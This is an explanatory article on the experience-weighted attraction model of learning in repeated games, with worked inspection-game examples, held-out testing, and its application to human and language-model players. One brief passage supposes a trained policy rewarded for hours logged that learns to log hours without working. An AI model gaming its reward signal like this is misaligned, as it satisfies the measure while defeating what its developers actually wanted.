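# Experience-Weighted Attraction as a Model of How AI Agents Learn Repeated Games

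## Repeated games, learning rules and held-out tests

Experience-weighted attraction (EWA) is a model of how players change their choices when they play the same game many times. The economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho introduced it in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (1999) to describe how people behave in laboratory experiments. The model keeps a score for each action, called its "attraction", updates the scores based on payoffs, and uses them to set the probability of each action. Camerer and Ho estimated the model's parameters on part of their data and used them to predict the rest. Researchers have since begun to fit EWA and related models to the choices of large language models.

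A game here is any situation in which what each player gets depends on what the others do. In a repeated game, the players face the same situation round after round and can respond to what happened earlier. Classical game theory looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, treat equilibrium as the point where a learning process may end. A learning rule describes that process.

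### One game, two ways to learn it

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play the inspection game. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer simultaneously chooses whether to inspect. The payoffs below are made up for illustration. Each cell shows the employee's points first and the employer's second.

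| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee works** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **Employee shirks** | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |

No pair of actions is stable here. An employee who expects an inspection should work, but an employer who expects work should skip the inspection, and an employee who expects no inspection should shirk. The only equilibrium has both sides choosing as if by the toss of a fair coin. That leaves open what a given employee will do in round five after a particular four rounds, such as these:

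| Round | Employee | Employer | Received payoff | Forgone payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | works | does not inspect | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | shirks | inspects | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | works | does not inspect | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | works | does not inspect | 2 | 4 |

The received payoff is what the employee's action earned. The forgone payoff is what the other action would have earned, given what the employer did. To work out the forgone payoff, the employee has to know the payoff table and see the employer's move.

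Choice reinforcement is the psychological rule that actions grow stronger when they pay, and it uses received payoffs only. Work has earned 2 points on each of three occasions. Shirking has earned nothing on its single trial. A player who learns this way will lean heavily towards work. (The name invites confusion with reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train AI systems on a numerical reward. Choice reinforcement is a hypothesis about how a player moves from one round to the next.)

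In fictitious play, the standard form of belief learning, the employee counts how often the employer has inspected, uses that frequency as a forecast, and favours the action with the highest expected payoff against it. One inspection in four rounds gives a forecast of 25%. Working then yields 2 for certain, while shirking yields 4 three-quarters of the time, for an expected payoff of 3. These four rounds therefore push a belief learner towards shirking, although they push a reinforcement learner towards work.

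The belief learner's figures of 2 and 3 are also the average payoffs that working and shirking would have earned over the four rounds, counting both received and forgone payoffs. The two rules are therefore more alike than they seem, and Camerer and Ho built EWA on that similarity. Its parameter δ sets how much forgone payoffs count relative to received ones.

Either rule still needs a step from scores to choices, since players do not pick the highest-scoring action every time. The usual device is the logit rule. If A is an action's score, then

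P(shirk) = e^(λ·A(shirk)) / [e^(λ·A(shirk)) + e^(λ·A(work))]

where λ says how sharply choice follows the scores. At λ = 0 the employee ignores them and picks at random. With the belief learner's scores of 3 and 2, λ = 1 gives shirking a probability of 0.73 and λ = 3 gives it 0.95. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. For the reinforcement learner, with average scores of 0 for shirking and 2 for work, λ = 1 gives shirking a probability of 0.12.

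### Scoring a prediction

Suppose the employee shirks in round five. Belief learning gave that choice a probability of 0.73 and choice reinforcement gave it 0.12, so the round counts in favour of belief learning. Log likelihood measures this evidence over a whole record by summing the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the choices the player made. The total is zero if the model gave every one of those choices a probability of one, and it falls as those probabilities fall. In round five, belief learning scores −0.31 and choice reinforcement −2.13.

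The hit rate, a cruder measure than log likelihood, is the share of rounds in which the player chose the action that the model rated most likely. A correct prediction counts the same whether the model gave the action a probability of 51% or 99%. Log likelihood scores the 99% prediction higher, and it heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

Either measure can mislead if the analyst computes it on the data used to fit the model. Suppose an employee shirks, shirks, works and shirks. One analyst models this player as shirking 75% of the time. Another records the sequence and assigns 99% probability to each move in it. Both then test their models on a second employee, who shirks, works, shirks and shirks.

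| Model | Log likelihood, first employee | Hit rate | Log likelihood, second employee | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | −2.77 | 50% by chance | −2.77 | 50% by chance |
| Shirks 75% of the time | −2.25 | 75% | −2.25 | 75% |
| The listed sequence | −0.04 | 100% | −9.23 | 50% |

The list looks nearly perfect on the first employee and does far worse than a coin toss on the second. This is overfitting: the model has absorbed accidents of one record along with whatever was regular in it. (The 75% model keeps its score only because the second employee happens to shirk equally often. A small drop would be normal.)

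A held-out test guards against overfitting. The analyst sets some cases aside, estimates the parameters on the others, and then scores the model on the held-out cases without changing the parameters. Camerer and colleagues estimated on 70% of their subjects and forecast the choices of the remaining 30%. Held-out tests can change how theories rank. In a 1997 working-paper version of the EWA article, choice reinforcement often beat belief learning on the data used for estimation but lost to it on the held-out data.

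The choice of held-out data matters because success at predicting later rounds by the same people doesn't guarantee success at predicting new people, or vice versa. Language models make this choice awkward, because a thousand games by one model still come from one player. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) split their rock-paper-scissors records by game. They searched for models of behaviour on the odd-numbered games and kept the even-numbered ones for the final assessment, estimating one set of parameters for each language model. A good score under that design supports predictions about further games by the same language model against the same kinds of opponent, but gives much weaker grounds for predictions about a different language model.

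### How an AI agent's play changes

An AI agent's play could change between round one and round fifty for several different reasons, whereas we would naturally attribute the same change in a person to learning. Training may have changed the agent's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it turns input into output. The weights may have stayed the same while the history of play given to the agent grew. Or someone may have replaced the model with a newer one.

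In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights so that actions with higher reward become more probable. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small networks this way on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Each game ran for 100 rounds, and the weights changed slowly, over many games.

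The same networks also adapted within a single game. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, they inferred the strategy from the moves so far and shifted to the best reply, with no change to their weights. This in-context adaptation is how a language model with fixed weights can respond to experience. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) put the rules and the history of play into a text prompt, asked for a move, added the result to the prompt and repeated this for ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even though the partner cooperated in every later round.

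An agent of this kind remembers only what the prompt contains. Wang and colleagues sent each move as a separate query with the complete history of up to 299 earlier rounds. Sohail and colleagues showed their language models only the last ten rounds of inspection games that lasted 150 rounds. Two experimenters could therefore find different "memories" in the same model. Including a history in the prompt also doesn't guarantee adaptation. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of models that improve through their context, reserves the term for cases where evidence in the context changes later decisions in a way that bears on the task.

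An agent's weights can change during use as well as in training. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) let a language model learn from a stream of related tasks, such as repairing one code library or querying one database. Without adaptation, the model succeeded on 28.8% of attempts on average. Keeping past attempts in the context raised that to 49.4%, and updating the weights as well raised it to 51.6%. These were single-agent tasks, but a developer could do the same with an agent that plays against others.

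Replacing the model is different, because the new model's behaviour need not depend on the game in progress. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models on 38 games and reports large shifts in cooperation between generations, in opposite directions for different providers. GPT-5 Mini, for example, defects 33 times as often as GPT-4o Mini.

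Such a change can be hard to see from outside. Anthropic states that it never updates the weights behind an existing model identifier and gives each new version a new identifier, although for some earlier models it also offers short aliases that point to the latest dated snapshot. Other model names are less reliable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Even a fixed model can behave differently if the provider changes the safety filters or default settings around it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls this version drift, and uses "product drift" for cases where a model is replaced or withdrawn.

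A learning model such as EWA takes a history of actions and payoffs and returns probabilities for the next action. In-context adaptation fits this form because only the history in the prompt changes between rounds. Weight updates could also fit when the reward comes from the game itself, but the natural unit of time is then a batch of games, and the analyst can often read the training algorithm instead. No such model covers the replacement of one agent with another, because no payoff in the game caused it. An analyst who misses the replacement will estimate one set of parameters for two different players.

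### Two kinds of overfitting

The analyst with the list of moves overfitted a record of behaviour. Machine-learning researchers also use "overfitting" for a fault in the agent itself, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

Using the payoffs in the table, a developer might train an employee policy against an employer that inspects every third round. The policy would learn to work in rounds three, six, nine and so on, and to shirk otherwise, earning 3.33 points a round. If the employer still inspected every third round but started in round one, the policy would shirk in every inspected round and work only in uninspected ones. Its earnings would fall to 2 points a round, the same as those of an employee who always works. The policy would have overfitted to its co-player, the other agent in the game.

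The policy can also overfit the payoffs. If the employer stays the same but the reward for unobserved shirking falls from 4 points to 1, the same policy earns 1.33 points a round, while steady work would earn 2. The reward signal may instead be at fault. If the developer wanted work done but rewarded hours logged, a policy could learn to log hours without working, and it would keep scoring well with every new employer as long as the score counted logged hours.

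Trained policies are prone to this partly because they generate their own training data. The positions in this data depend on the policy's earlier moves, and each resembles the one before. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that a lot of training can then amount to a small effective dataset, and that the policy may do badly on new problems.

An agent's performance can also depend on who it plays with. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) describes how agents that train together can settle on an "arbitrary handshake", a convention that fails when a new partner doesn't follow it. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) tested agents in a game of tag with two chasers and a runner. It reports that chasers trained with a common method, independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), did well in training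 but much worse with an unfamiliar partner or runner. IPPO doesn't always lead to this failure, however. The 2025 study also used it, in a game with observers and drones, and found that its agents coordinated well with teammates they had never met.

The result again depends on what the tester holds out. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) paired policies from different training runs in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Policies trained by playing with copies of themselves often converged on the same strategy, so they played well with policies from other runs of that method. They often earned close to nothing with policies trained by other methods. A tester who drew new partners only from further runs of the same method could have missed this problem.

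An analyst's model that overfits predicts poorly, while a policy that overfits loses reward or earns reward that no longer tracks what the developer wanted. Either can happen without the other. The model "works every third round" would predict the employee policy above almost perfectly in fresh games, even as the policy kept losing points to the rescheduled employer. Conversely, every simple model might fail to predict a policy that copes with any employer.

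Two questions remain, and they require different evidence. The first is whether EWA describes how AI agents adapt to other agents well enough to predict choices held out of the fitting. The second is whether a similar test can show that a policy trained on reward has overfitted. In that test, the tester freezes the policy and runs it on cases held out of its training.

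## How the experience-weighted attraction rule works

From round to round, an EWA player keeps a number for each action, called its attraction, and a single experience weight, which measures how much past play the attractions are based on. After each round, the player updates the experience weight, then the attractions, and then picks its next action using the logit rule's probabilities.

### One round in order

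The experience weight after round t is

N(t) = ρ·N(t−1) + 1

Each round, the rule multiplies the previous experience weight, N, by ρ and then adds 1. If ρ = 0.9 and N(0) = 1, the weight rises to 1.9, then 2.71, and gradually approaches a limit of 1/(1−ρ) = 10.

The attraction of action j then becomes

A_j(t) = [φ·N(t−1)·A_j(t−1) + w_j·π_j(t)] / N(t)

Here π_j(t) is the payoff to action j against the moves the other players made in round t. The weight w_j is 1 for the action the player chose and δ for every other action, so the update counts the full payoff the player received and a fraction δ of each forgone payoff. The logit rule, with λ as before, then turns the attractions into probabilities for the next round.

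Suppose that in the first round of the inspection game the employee works and gets 2 points, while shirking would have earned 4. Suppose also that N(0) = 1, both attractions start at 0, φ = ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The experience weight becomes 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9. The attraction of working becomes 2/1.9, or 1.05, and the attraction of shirking becomes 4δ/1.9. If δ = 0, the attraction of shirking stays at 0 and the chance of working in round two is 0.74. If δ = 0.5, half of 4 equals the 2 points received, so the attractions are equal and the chance is 0.50. If δ = 1, the attraction of shirking rises to 2.11 and the chance of working falls to 0.26.

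Running the rule through all four rounds of the employee's record gives these chances of working next:

| δ | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The inspection in round two caught the employee shirking, and the two lower rows swing towards work afterwards. The top row moves the other way. With δ = 0, an action the player leaves alone takes in nothing, so the attraction of working decays from 1.05 to 0.66 over a round in which working would have been the better choice. (The reinforcement learner of the previous section averaged payoffs over the rounds in which it had tried an action. EWA's average runs over all rounds and counts a zero for each round without a trial.)

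### What the parameters mean

Camerer and colleagues interpret δ as the strength of a slow, deliberate process in which a player considers whether another action would have done better. This process runs alongside an automatic one that strengthens whatever action the player just took. They also allow that a player may discount forgone payoffs because the information about them is unreliable. An estimated δ of 0.3, for example, is therefore equally consistent with a player who seldom considers the alternatives and one who considers them constantly but doubts the information about their payoffs.

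The zero point of the payoffs also matters whenever δ is below 1. Suppose every payoff the employee can get rises by 10 points. At δ = 0.5, working is now credited with 12 and shirking with half of 14, so the chance of working in round two rises from 0.50 to 0.93, even though the difference between the two actions' payoffs is unchanged. At δ = 1, the extra points cancel. Camerer and colleagues subtract the lowest payoff from all the others so that none is negative. This choice of zero point is a convention, and an estimate of δ depends on it.

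φ sets how fast old payoffs fade. At φ = 0.9, a payoff from seven rounds ago counts for a little less than half of a fresh one. The player may simply have forgotten it, or may have discarded it on purpose because the others seem to have changed their ways. (Self-tuning EWA, the version that computes φ from the player's experience, builds on the second reading.)

κ sets ρ through the formula ρ = φ(1−κ), and so decides whether attractions behave like averages or like sums. At κ = 0, ρ equals φ, and the attractions stay within the range of the payoffs. At κ = 1, ρ is zero, N(t) stays at 1, and the payoffs pile up. Take the employee with δ = 0 again. Averaging gives a 0.78 chance of working in round five, while summing gives 0.995. A summing player locks in to a favourite action much sooner, and Camerer and colleagues loosely compare high κ to exploiting a known good action, and low κ to exploring.

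The difference between summing and averaging partly disappears in long games. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (2017), Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues note that once the experience weight has settled, the two differ only in the scale of the attractions, which a change in λ can undo. With φ = 0.9, a summing player with λ = 0.1 then chooses like an averaging player with λ = 1. It is therefore hard to estimate κ and λ separately from late-round data. Pangallo and colleagues add that the experience weight often settles within two or three rounds, but this depends on fast discounting. With ρ = 0.9 and N(0) = 1, the weight takes 21 rounds to reach 9, still short of its limit of 10, and many experiments are over by then.

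λ has no meaning apart from the units of payoff. If an experimenter multiplies all payoffs by ten, a λ one-tenth as large gives the same choices. A low λ looks like a defect, since the player often passes over the action with the higher score, but it need not be one. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) describes simulations in which λ itself evolves under several learning rules, all of them special cases of EWA. For each rule, λ settles at a finite value in some games, most often in those with more than one equilibrium. There, a noisy learner can end up at the equilibrium it prefers.

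### Starting values

The starting attractions determine the first choice, and N(0) determines how many rounds of evidence they count for. In the example with δ = 1, one round lowered the chance of working from 0.50 to 0.26. If N(0) had been 10, the same round would have lowered it only to 0.45.

Researchers differ in how they choose these numbers. Camerer and colleagues fix N(0) at 1 because its value made little difference to their fits. They take starting attractions from first-round choices, or compute them from a separate model of how many steps ahead people reason in a new game. Sohail and colleagues set N(0) and the starting attractions by hand for both people and language models, and left δ, φ and ρ free.

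In some games, the starting attractions almost entirely determine the outcome. Camerer and colleagues analyse one in which groups of seven people pick numbers from 1 to 14, and each person's payoff depends on their own number and the group's median. The game has one equilibrium at 3 and another at 12, which pays about twice as much. The five groups that started with a median below 7 all drifted to the low equilibrium, and the five that started above 7 all reached the high one. A model with exactly the right updating rule could therefore still predict the wrong equilibrium if its starting attractions were wrong.

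### What the player has to know

To run the rule, a player needs its own full payoff table, its own last action and the others' last actions. It doesn't need the earlier history, because the attractions and the experience weight summarise it. It also doesn't need the others' payoffs, except perhaps to form a first guess about their play, as the lecture notes *Why Learning in Games?* point out. A player using choice reinforcement needs only its own actions and what they earned, and might not even realise that it is in a game.

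EWA relies on forgone payoffs, which Camerer and colleagues call its "fuel", but players may not know what these were. An employee who worked all day may never find out whether an inspector was on duty, and so whether shirking would have paid 0 or 4. Camerer and colleagues suggest stand-ins, such as the average of the possible values. Here the average is 2, which would leave an employee with δ = 1 undecided between working and shirking, whereas the true payoff gave a 0.74 chance of shirking. An analyst fitting the model also has to decide what the player took the forgone payoff to be.

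### The special cases

Setting the parameters to particular values turns EWA into older learning rules.

| Rule | δ | φ | κ | What the attraction of an action measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative reinforcement | 0 | any | 1 | Discounted sum of its received payoffs |
| Average reinforcement | 0 | any | 0 | Discounted average of its received payoffs, with zeros for rounds not played |
| Weighted fictitious play | 1 | between 0 and 1 | 0 | Expected payoff, with recent rounds counting more |
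| Standard fictitious play | 1 | 1 | 0 | Expected payoff against the whole record |
| Best reply to the last round | 1 | 0 | any | Payoff against the others' last moves |

The two reinforcement rules follow from the attraction equation when δ = 0, so that unchosen actions' attractions gain no payoff. If κ = 1 and N(0) = 1, the experience weight drops out, and the chosen action's new attraction is φ·A_j(t−1) plus its payoff. If κ = 0, the sum is still divided by N(t), which makes it an average.

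The belief rules take a little more work. A weighted fictitious player keeps a count c_k for each action k that the other player might take. After every round it multiplies all the counts by ρ and adds 1 to the count of the action it has just seen. The total of the counts therefore goes from N(t−1) to ρ·N(t−1) + 1, which is the experience weight of EWA under another name. The player's belief that the other will choose k is c_k/N(t). Writing π(j,k) for what action j pays against k, the expected payoff of j is

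E_j(t) = Σ_k π(j,k)·c_k(t) / N(t)

Now replace each count by its old value times ρ, plus 1 for the observed action. The old counts contribute ρ·N(t−1)·E_j(t−1), and the observed action contributes π_j(t), the payoff of j against the move the other player made. So

E_j(t) = [ρ·N(t−1)·E_j(t−1) + π_j(t)] / N(t)

This is the attraction equation with δ = 1 and φ = ρ, and beliefs no longer appear in it. Belief learning is therefore reinforcement with full weight on forgone payoffs. A player can follow the rule by forecasting the opponent's play and calculating expected payoffs, or by scoring every action by the payoff it would have earned, without thinking about the opponent. Both procedures lead to the same choices, so it is impossible to tell from a record of choices which one a player used.

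This holds in the inspection game. Suppose the employee starts with a count of 0.5 for each of the employer's actions. After a round without inspection, the counts are 1.45 for no inspection and 0.45 for inspection, so the employee puts the chance of no inspection at 0.76. Shirking then has an expected payoff of 3.05 and working has 2. The gap of 1.05 matches the gap in the earlier example at δ = 1, and so does the 0.26 chance of working. The attractions in that example were lower (2.11 and 1.05) because they started at 0. Working always pays 2, so no belief could give it an expected payoff of 0. Strictly, a belief learner therefore needs both the right parameters and starting attractions that some belief could produce. The different starting attractions don't change the choice probabilities here because the logit rule depends only on the gap between attractions, and both versions start with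 no gap.

The parameter ρ sets how fast the counts fade. Joseph Wang's lecture slides, *Learning* (2025), use a game in which the other player chooses left or right. The player starts with counts of 3 for left and 2 for right, a belief of 60% in left, and then sees left. The belief in left becomes (3ρ + 1)/(5ρ + 1), which is 67% at ρ = 1, where every round counts equally, and 100% at ρ = 0, where only the last round counts. With no memory, ρ is zero whatever κ is, so κ has no effect. Even this player makes noisy choices, though, and Pangallo and colleagues point out that a strict best reply to the last round also requires λ to grow without limit.

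Camerer and colleagues place these rules in a cube whose three axes are δ, φ and κ. Average and cumulative reinforcement are opposite edges of the face where δ = 0. Weighted fictitious play is one edge of the opposite face, where δ = 1, with best reply to the last round at one end and standard fictitious play at the other. The rest of the cube contains rules that nobody had named. The employee with δ = 0.5, φ = 0.9 and κ = 0 is midway between average reinforcement and weighted fictitious play. The cube has no axes for λ or the starting values, so two players at the same point can still behave quite differently.

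Experience-weighted attraction does not cover every reinforcement rule. *Why Learning in Games?* describes one by the economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth in which the chosen action gets most of the received payoff and the other actions share the rest equally. This keeps a player experimenting, but no value of δ reproduces it, because the rule strengthens each unchosen action by a share of the payoff the player received, regardless of what that action would have earned. Erev and Roth also make the probability of an action proportional to its attraction, whereas the examples here use the logit rule. This is a smaller difference, because Camerer and Ho leave the choice rule open and offer the logit as one option.

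### Players who expect others to learn

An EWA player responds to what the others have done without accounting for the fact that they are adapting too, so two such players can keep reacting to each other indefinitely. Pangallo and colleagues studied simplified EWA players in all two-player, two-action games. They found that quick learners never settle at the equilibrium in games like the inspection game, where no pair of actions is stable. Their play instead cycles or becomes chaotic in the technical sense. In games that have a stable pair of actions, the same quick learners converge on one. A player who noticed a cycle could exploit it, but plain EWA players never do.

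Camerer and colleagues therefore add a second kind of player, whom they call sophisticated. A sophisticated player uses the learning model to forecast how the adaptive players will choose next and then favours good replies to the forecast. They compare this to a soldier who aims ahead of a moving target. If α′ is the share of the population that a sophisticated player believes to be sophisticated as well, its attraction for action j is

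A_j = Σ_k [α′·P_k(sophisticated) + (1−α′)·P_k(adaptive)]·π(j,k)

where each P_k is the probability that a player of that kind chooses k in the coming round.

After the four rounds of the inspection game, an employer who learns by standard fictitious play has seen the employee shirk once and so expects a 25% chance of shirking. Skipping the inspection then has an expected payoff of 2.25, against 1.75 for inspecting. A sophisticated employer who assumes the employee is an adaptive learner with δ = 1 applies the model to the employee and predicts a 71% chance of shirking. This employer leans toward inspecting, which now has an expected payoff of 1.29, against 0.87 for skipping, even though both employers have seen the same history. The sophisticated employer's prediction requires knowing the employee's payoffs, which plain EWA does not use.

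If everyone is sophisticated and believes that everyone else is too, each forecast depends on all the others, and past play no longer affects the calculation. The model then becomes quantal response equilibrium, in which players make noisy choices but correctly predict the probabilities of one another's choices. As λ grows, this approaches ordinary equilibrium. Sophisticated EWA therefore includes both pure learning and equilibrium as special cases.

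Camerer and colleagues estimated the mixture on a guessing game in which each person names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Numbers fall from round to round, so a player who expects this should go lower than past rounds suggest. Among first-time players, an estimated 24% were sophisticated, and these players appeared to think that nobody else was. Among people playing a second ten-round game, the estimate rose to 77%, and the sophisticated players appeared to think that 41% of the others were sophisticated too. Adding sophistication to the model raised the log likelihood on held-out data from −992 to −968 for first-time players and from −925 to −710 for experienced players. The much larger gain for experienced players suggests that they had learned during the first game that others learn.

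### Teaching

The sophisticated employer looks one round ahead. When the same players meet repeatedly, a player may do better by accepting a poor payoff now to change what the others learn. Camerer and colleagues call this strategic teaching. It can help both sides, as when someone builds trust, or only the teacher, as when an established firm fights early competitors at a loss to deter later ones.

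The main case is a lending game from a 1988 experiment. One borrower faces eight lenders in turn, and each lender has seen what happened with the earlier lenders. Most borrowers have the "normal" payoffs below, but the experimenters paid some "honest" borrowers more for repaying than for defaulting.

| Outcome | Lender | Normal borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Loan, borrower defaults | −100 | 150 |
| Loan, borrower repays | 40 | 60 |
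| No loan | 10 | 10 |

In a single round, a normal borrower should default. Over eight rounds, a borrower who defaults on the first loan and never gets another earns 150 + 7 × 10 = 220. One who repays seven times and defaults on the last loan earns 7 × 60 + 150 = 570, if the lenders keep lending.

Plain EWA cannot represent the borrower's reason for repaying, which is to influence what later lenders do. It calculates forgone payoffs with the other players' moves in that round held fixed, and it has no term for the effect on later rounds. Suppose the borrower repays a loan, with payoffs measured relative to the borrower's lowest payoff of 10. Repaying is then reinforced by 50 and defaulting by 140δ, so for any δ above 0.36, each repaid loan strengthens defaulting more than repaying. A lower δ might keep the borrower repaying out of habit, but habit gives it no reason to switch to defaulting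 in the last rounds.

Plain EWA also does not account for who is playing whom. Given the same record of moves and payoffs, it makes the same prediction for people who will meet again and for people who face a stranger every round. Camerer and colleagues cite experiments in which people behave differently in these two settings, generally reaching better joint results when they keep the same partner.

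In the teaching model, some borrowers are teachers, who plan ahead. A teacher values repaying and defaulting by adding the expected payoff in the current round to the highest total it can expect from the remaining rounds, given how its actions will change the lenders' attractions. Lenders learn without planning, drawing on earlier rounds with the current borrower and on the same round in earlier series (in round five, for example, they also use the fifth rounds of earlier series).

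Camerer and colleagues estimated the teaching model on 70% of the eight-round series and used it to predict the rest. It predicted 75.8% of the held-out choices correctly, compared with 72.3% for their benchmark, a version of quantal response equilibrium for games with several stages. The lead is modest, but the benchmark reached its score by assuming that 91% of borrowers with normal payoffs simply prefer to repay. It therefore missed the jump in defaults in the last two rounds. The teaching model captured the jump, although it put the final-round default rate too low. Because the benchmark is an equilibrium model, the comparison doesn't directly show how much teaching improves on learning alone. The estimated share of teachers among borrowers is more relevant to that question. It was 89%, and it would be zero if all borrowers were purely adaptive. In *A learning-based model of repeated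 games with incomplete information*, Chong, Camerer and Ho tested a related model in which some long-run players are short-sighted while others teach.

Another remedy is to keep the equations but change what counts as an action. In most applications, as in *Towards a taxonomy* (2021), the players choose among the moves of a single round, such as "cooperate" or "defect". In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff against either move, so an EWA player with δ = 1 and no initial preference will always be more likely to defect, however its partner behaves. If "cooperate as long as the partner did so last time" were itself an action with its own attraction, the player could learn it. Camerer and colleagues left such strategies to later work, and researchers have since taken a version that conditions on both players' recent moves and fitted it to language models. This version lets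 a player learn to reciprocate, but the player still doesn't plan what its partner will learn.

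## How the model was tested on human players, and what the tests missed

Camerer and Ho first tested EWA on three sets of data from laboratory games, holding out part of the data. The estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so people seemed to give a forgone payoff about half the weight of a received one. The estimates of φ ran from about 0.8 to 1. That is a wide range, because after ten rounds a payoff keeps about a tenth of its weight at φ = 0.8 and all of it at φ = 1. The estimates of ρ ran from 0 to φ, so people behaved as if they summed payoffs in some games and averaged them in others.

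Camerer and Ho generally rejected choice reinforcement and belief learning in favour of EWA, although belief learning did better in some constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. EWA includes belief learning as a special case, so it can always fit the estimation data at least as well. Belief learning can do better only in predicting held-out choices, or when EWA is penalised for its extra parameters. Where it does, the extra parameters have probably fitted noise in the sample.

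In Camerer and Ho's working paper, reinforcement often fitted better than belief learning but predicted worse. A likely reason is that reinforcement is more flexible. A reinforcement learner can start with any attractions, whereas a belief learner's starting attractions have to follow from some belief about the other player. Free starting values help a model match the early choices in one sample but may help little outside it.

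### Seven games and new players

In a larger test on seven games, Camerer and colleagues held out 30% of each game's players, leaving 4,674 choices to predict. The previous section described two of the games: the one with equilibria at 3 and 12, which they call the continental divide, and the guessing game, which they call the beauty contest. In a third, the price-matching game, two sellers each name a price from 80 to 200 and both earn the lower price. The seller who named it also gets a bonus, and the other pays a penalty of the same size. The rest were a second game about a group's median choice, a patent race, a choice between two markets of different sizes (the "pots"), and a set of games in which the only equilibrium has players randomising, as in the inspection game.

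Full EWA had five parameters to estimate and self-tuning EWA had one. Weighted fictitious play, which represented belief learning, had two parameters, as did a version of reinforcement learning that accounts for how much payoffs vary. Quantal response equilibrium was the benchmark without learning, since it gives the same probabilities in every round. Each cell below shows the hit rate and then the log likelihood on the held-out players.

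| Game | Hit rate by chance | Self-tuning EWA | Full EWA | Reinforcement | Belief learning | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental divide | 7% | 47%, −470 | 47%, −460 | 45%, −557 | 25%, −565 | 5%, −806 |
| Median choice | 14% | 74%, −104 | 79%, −83 | 74%, −105 | 82%, −95 | 49%, −285 |
| Beauty contest | 1% | 8%, −2,119 | 6%, −2,042 | 6%, −2,504 | 7%, −2,051 | 4%, −2,497 |
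| Price matching | 0.8% | 46%, −445 | 43%, −443 | 41%, −561 | 36%, −465 | 27%, −720 |
| Randomising games | 21% | 36%, −1,382 | 36%, −1,387 | 33%, −1,392 | 34%, −1,405 | 35%, −1,400 |
| Patent race | 18% | 65%, −1,897 | 65%, −1,878 | 65%, −1,864 | 53%, −2,279 | 40%, −2,914 |
| Pots | 50% | 70%, −436 | 70%, −437 | 70%, −429 | 66%, −471 | 51%, −509 |
| Pooled | | 51%, −6,852 | 49%, −7,100 | 46%, −9,128 | 40%, −7,935 | 36%, −9,037 |

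For the pooled row, Camerer and colleagues fitted each model with a single set of parameters across all seven games, except for λ, which could differ between games. Self-tuning EWA came first on both measures. Pooling did not restrict it, because λ is the only parameter it estimates, but full EWA had to use the same δ, φ and κ in a patent race as in a beauty contest. When full EWA could have its own parameters for each game, it predicted better, with log likelihoods summing to −6,730 over the seven games, against −6,853 for self-tuning EWA. The pooled result still counts in favor of self-tuning EWA, because it suggests that the formulas it uses to compute δ, φ and κ from a player's experience track real differences between games.

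In the pooled row, reinforcement learning has a higher hit rate than belief learning, 46% against 40%, but a worse log likelihood. Across the 4,674 choices, reinforcement gave the action the player took an average probability (a geometric mean) of 14%, and belief learning gave it 18%. Reinforcement's average was lower because it gave very low probabilities to many of the choices it missed.

Other models beat EWA in some games. Reinforcement had the best log likelihood in the patent race and the pots, and belief learning had the best hit rate in the median game. In the randomising games, no learning model did much better than the benchmark without learning. Self-tuning EWA beat quantal response there by 18 points of log likelihood over 960 choices, so tracking each player's experience raised the average probability on the chosen action by about 2%. Camerer and colleagues report that, across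 a wider set of about 40 data sets to which they and others have applied EWA, it often predicts better than its special cases, except in randomising games, where reinforcement does equally well.

### Where the older rules went wrong

Three of the games show what the intermediate values of δ contribute. In the continental divide game, late choices clustered tightly around 12 and more loosely around 3. Belief learning cannot produce this difference. When the group's median is 12, choosing 12 pays 112 cents and choosing 11 or 13 pays 110. When the median is 3, choosing 3 pays 60 cents and choosing 2 or 4 pays 58. A one-step mistake costs 2 cents in both cases. The logit rule responds only to differences in payoff, so a belief learner's choices must be equally spread out around both numbers.

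With δ below 1, the level of the payoffs matters. If the lowest payoff in the table, −217, counts as zero, a player at 12 receives 329 and a player at 3 receives 277. At δ = 0.5, a player who chooses 12 credits that choice with 329 and each neighbouring choice with half of 327, a gap of 165.5. Around 3, the gap is 139.5. The player at the better equilibrium therefore settles on it more firmly, as people did. A different zero point would change the relative size of the two gaps.

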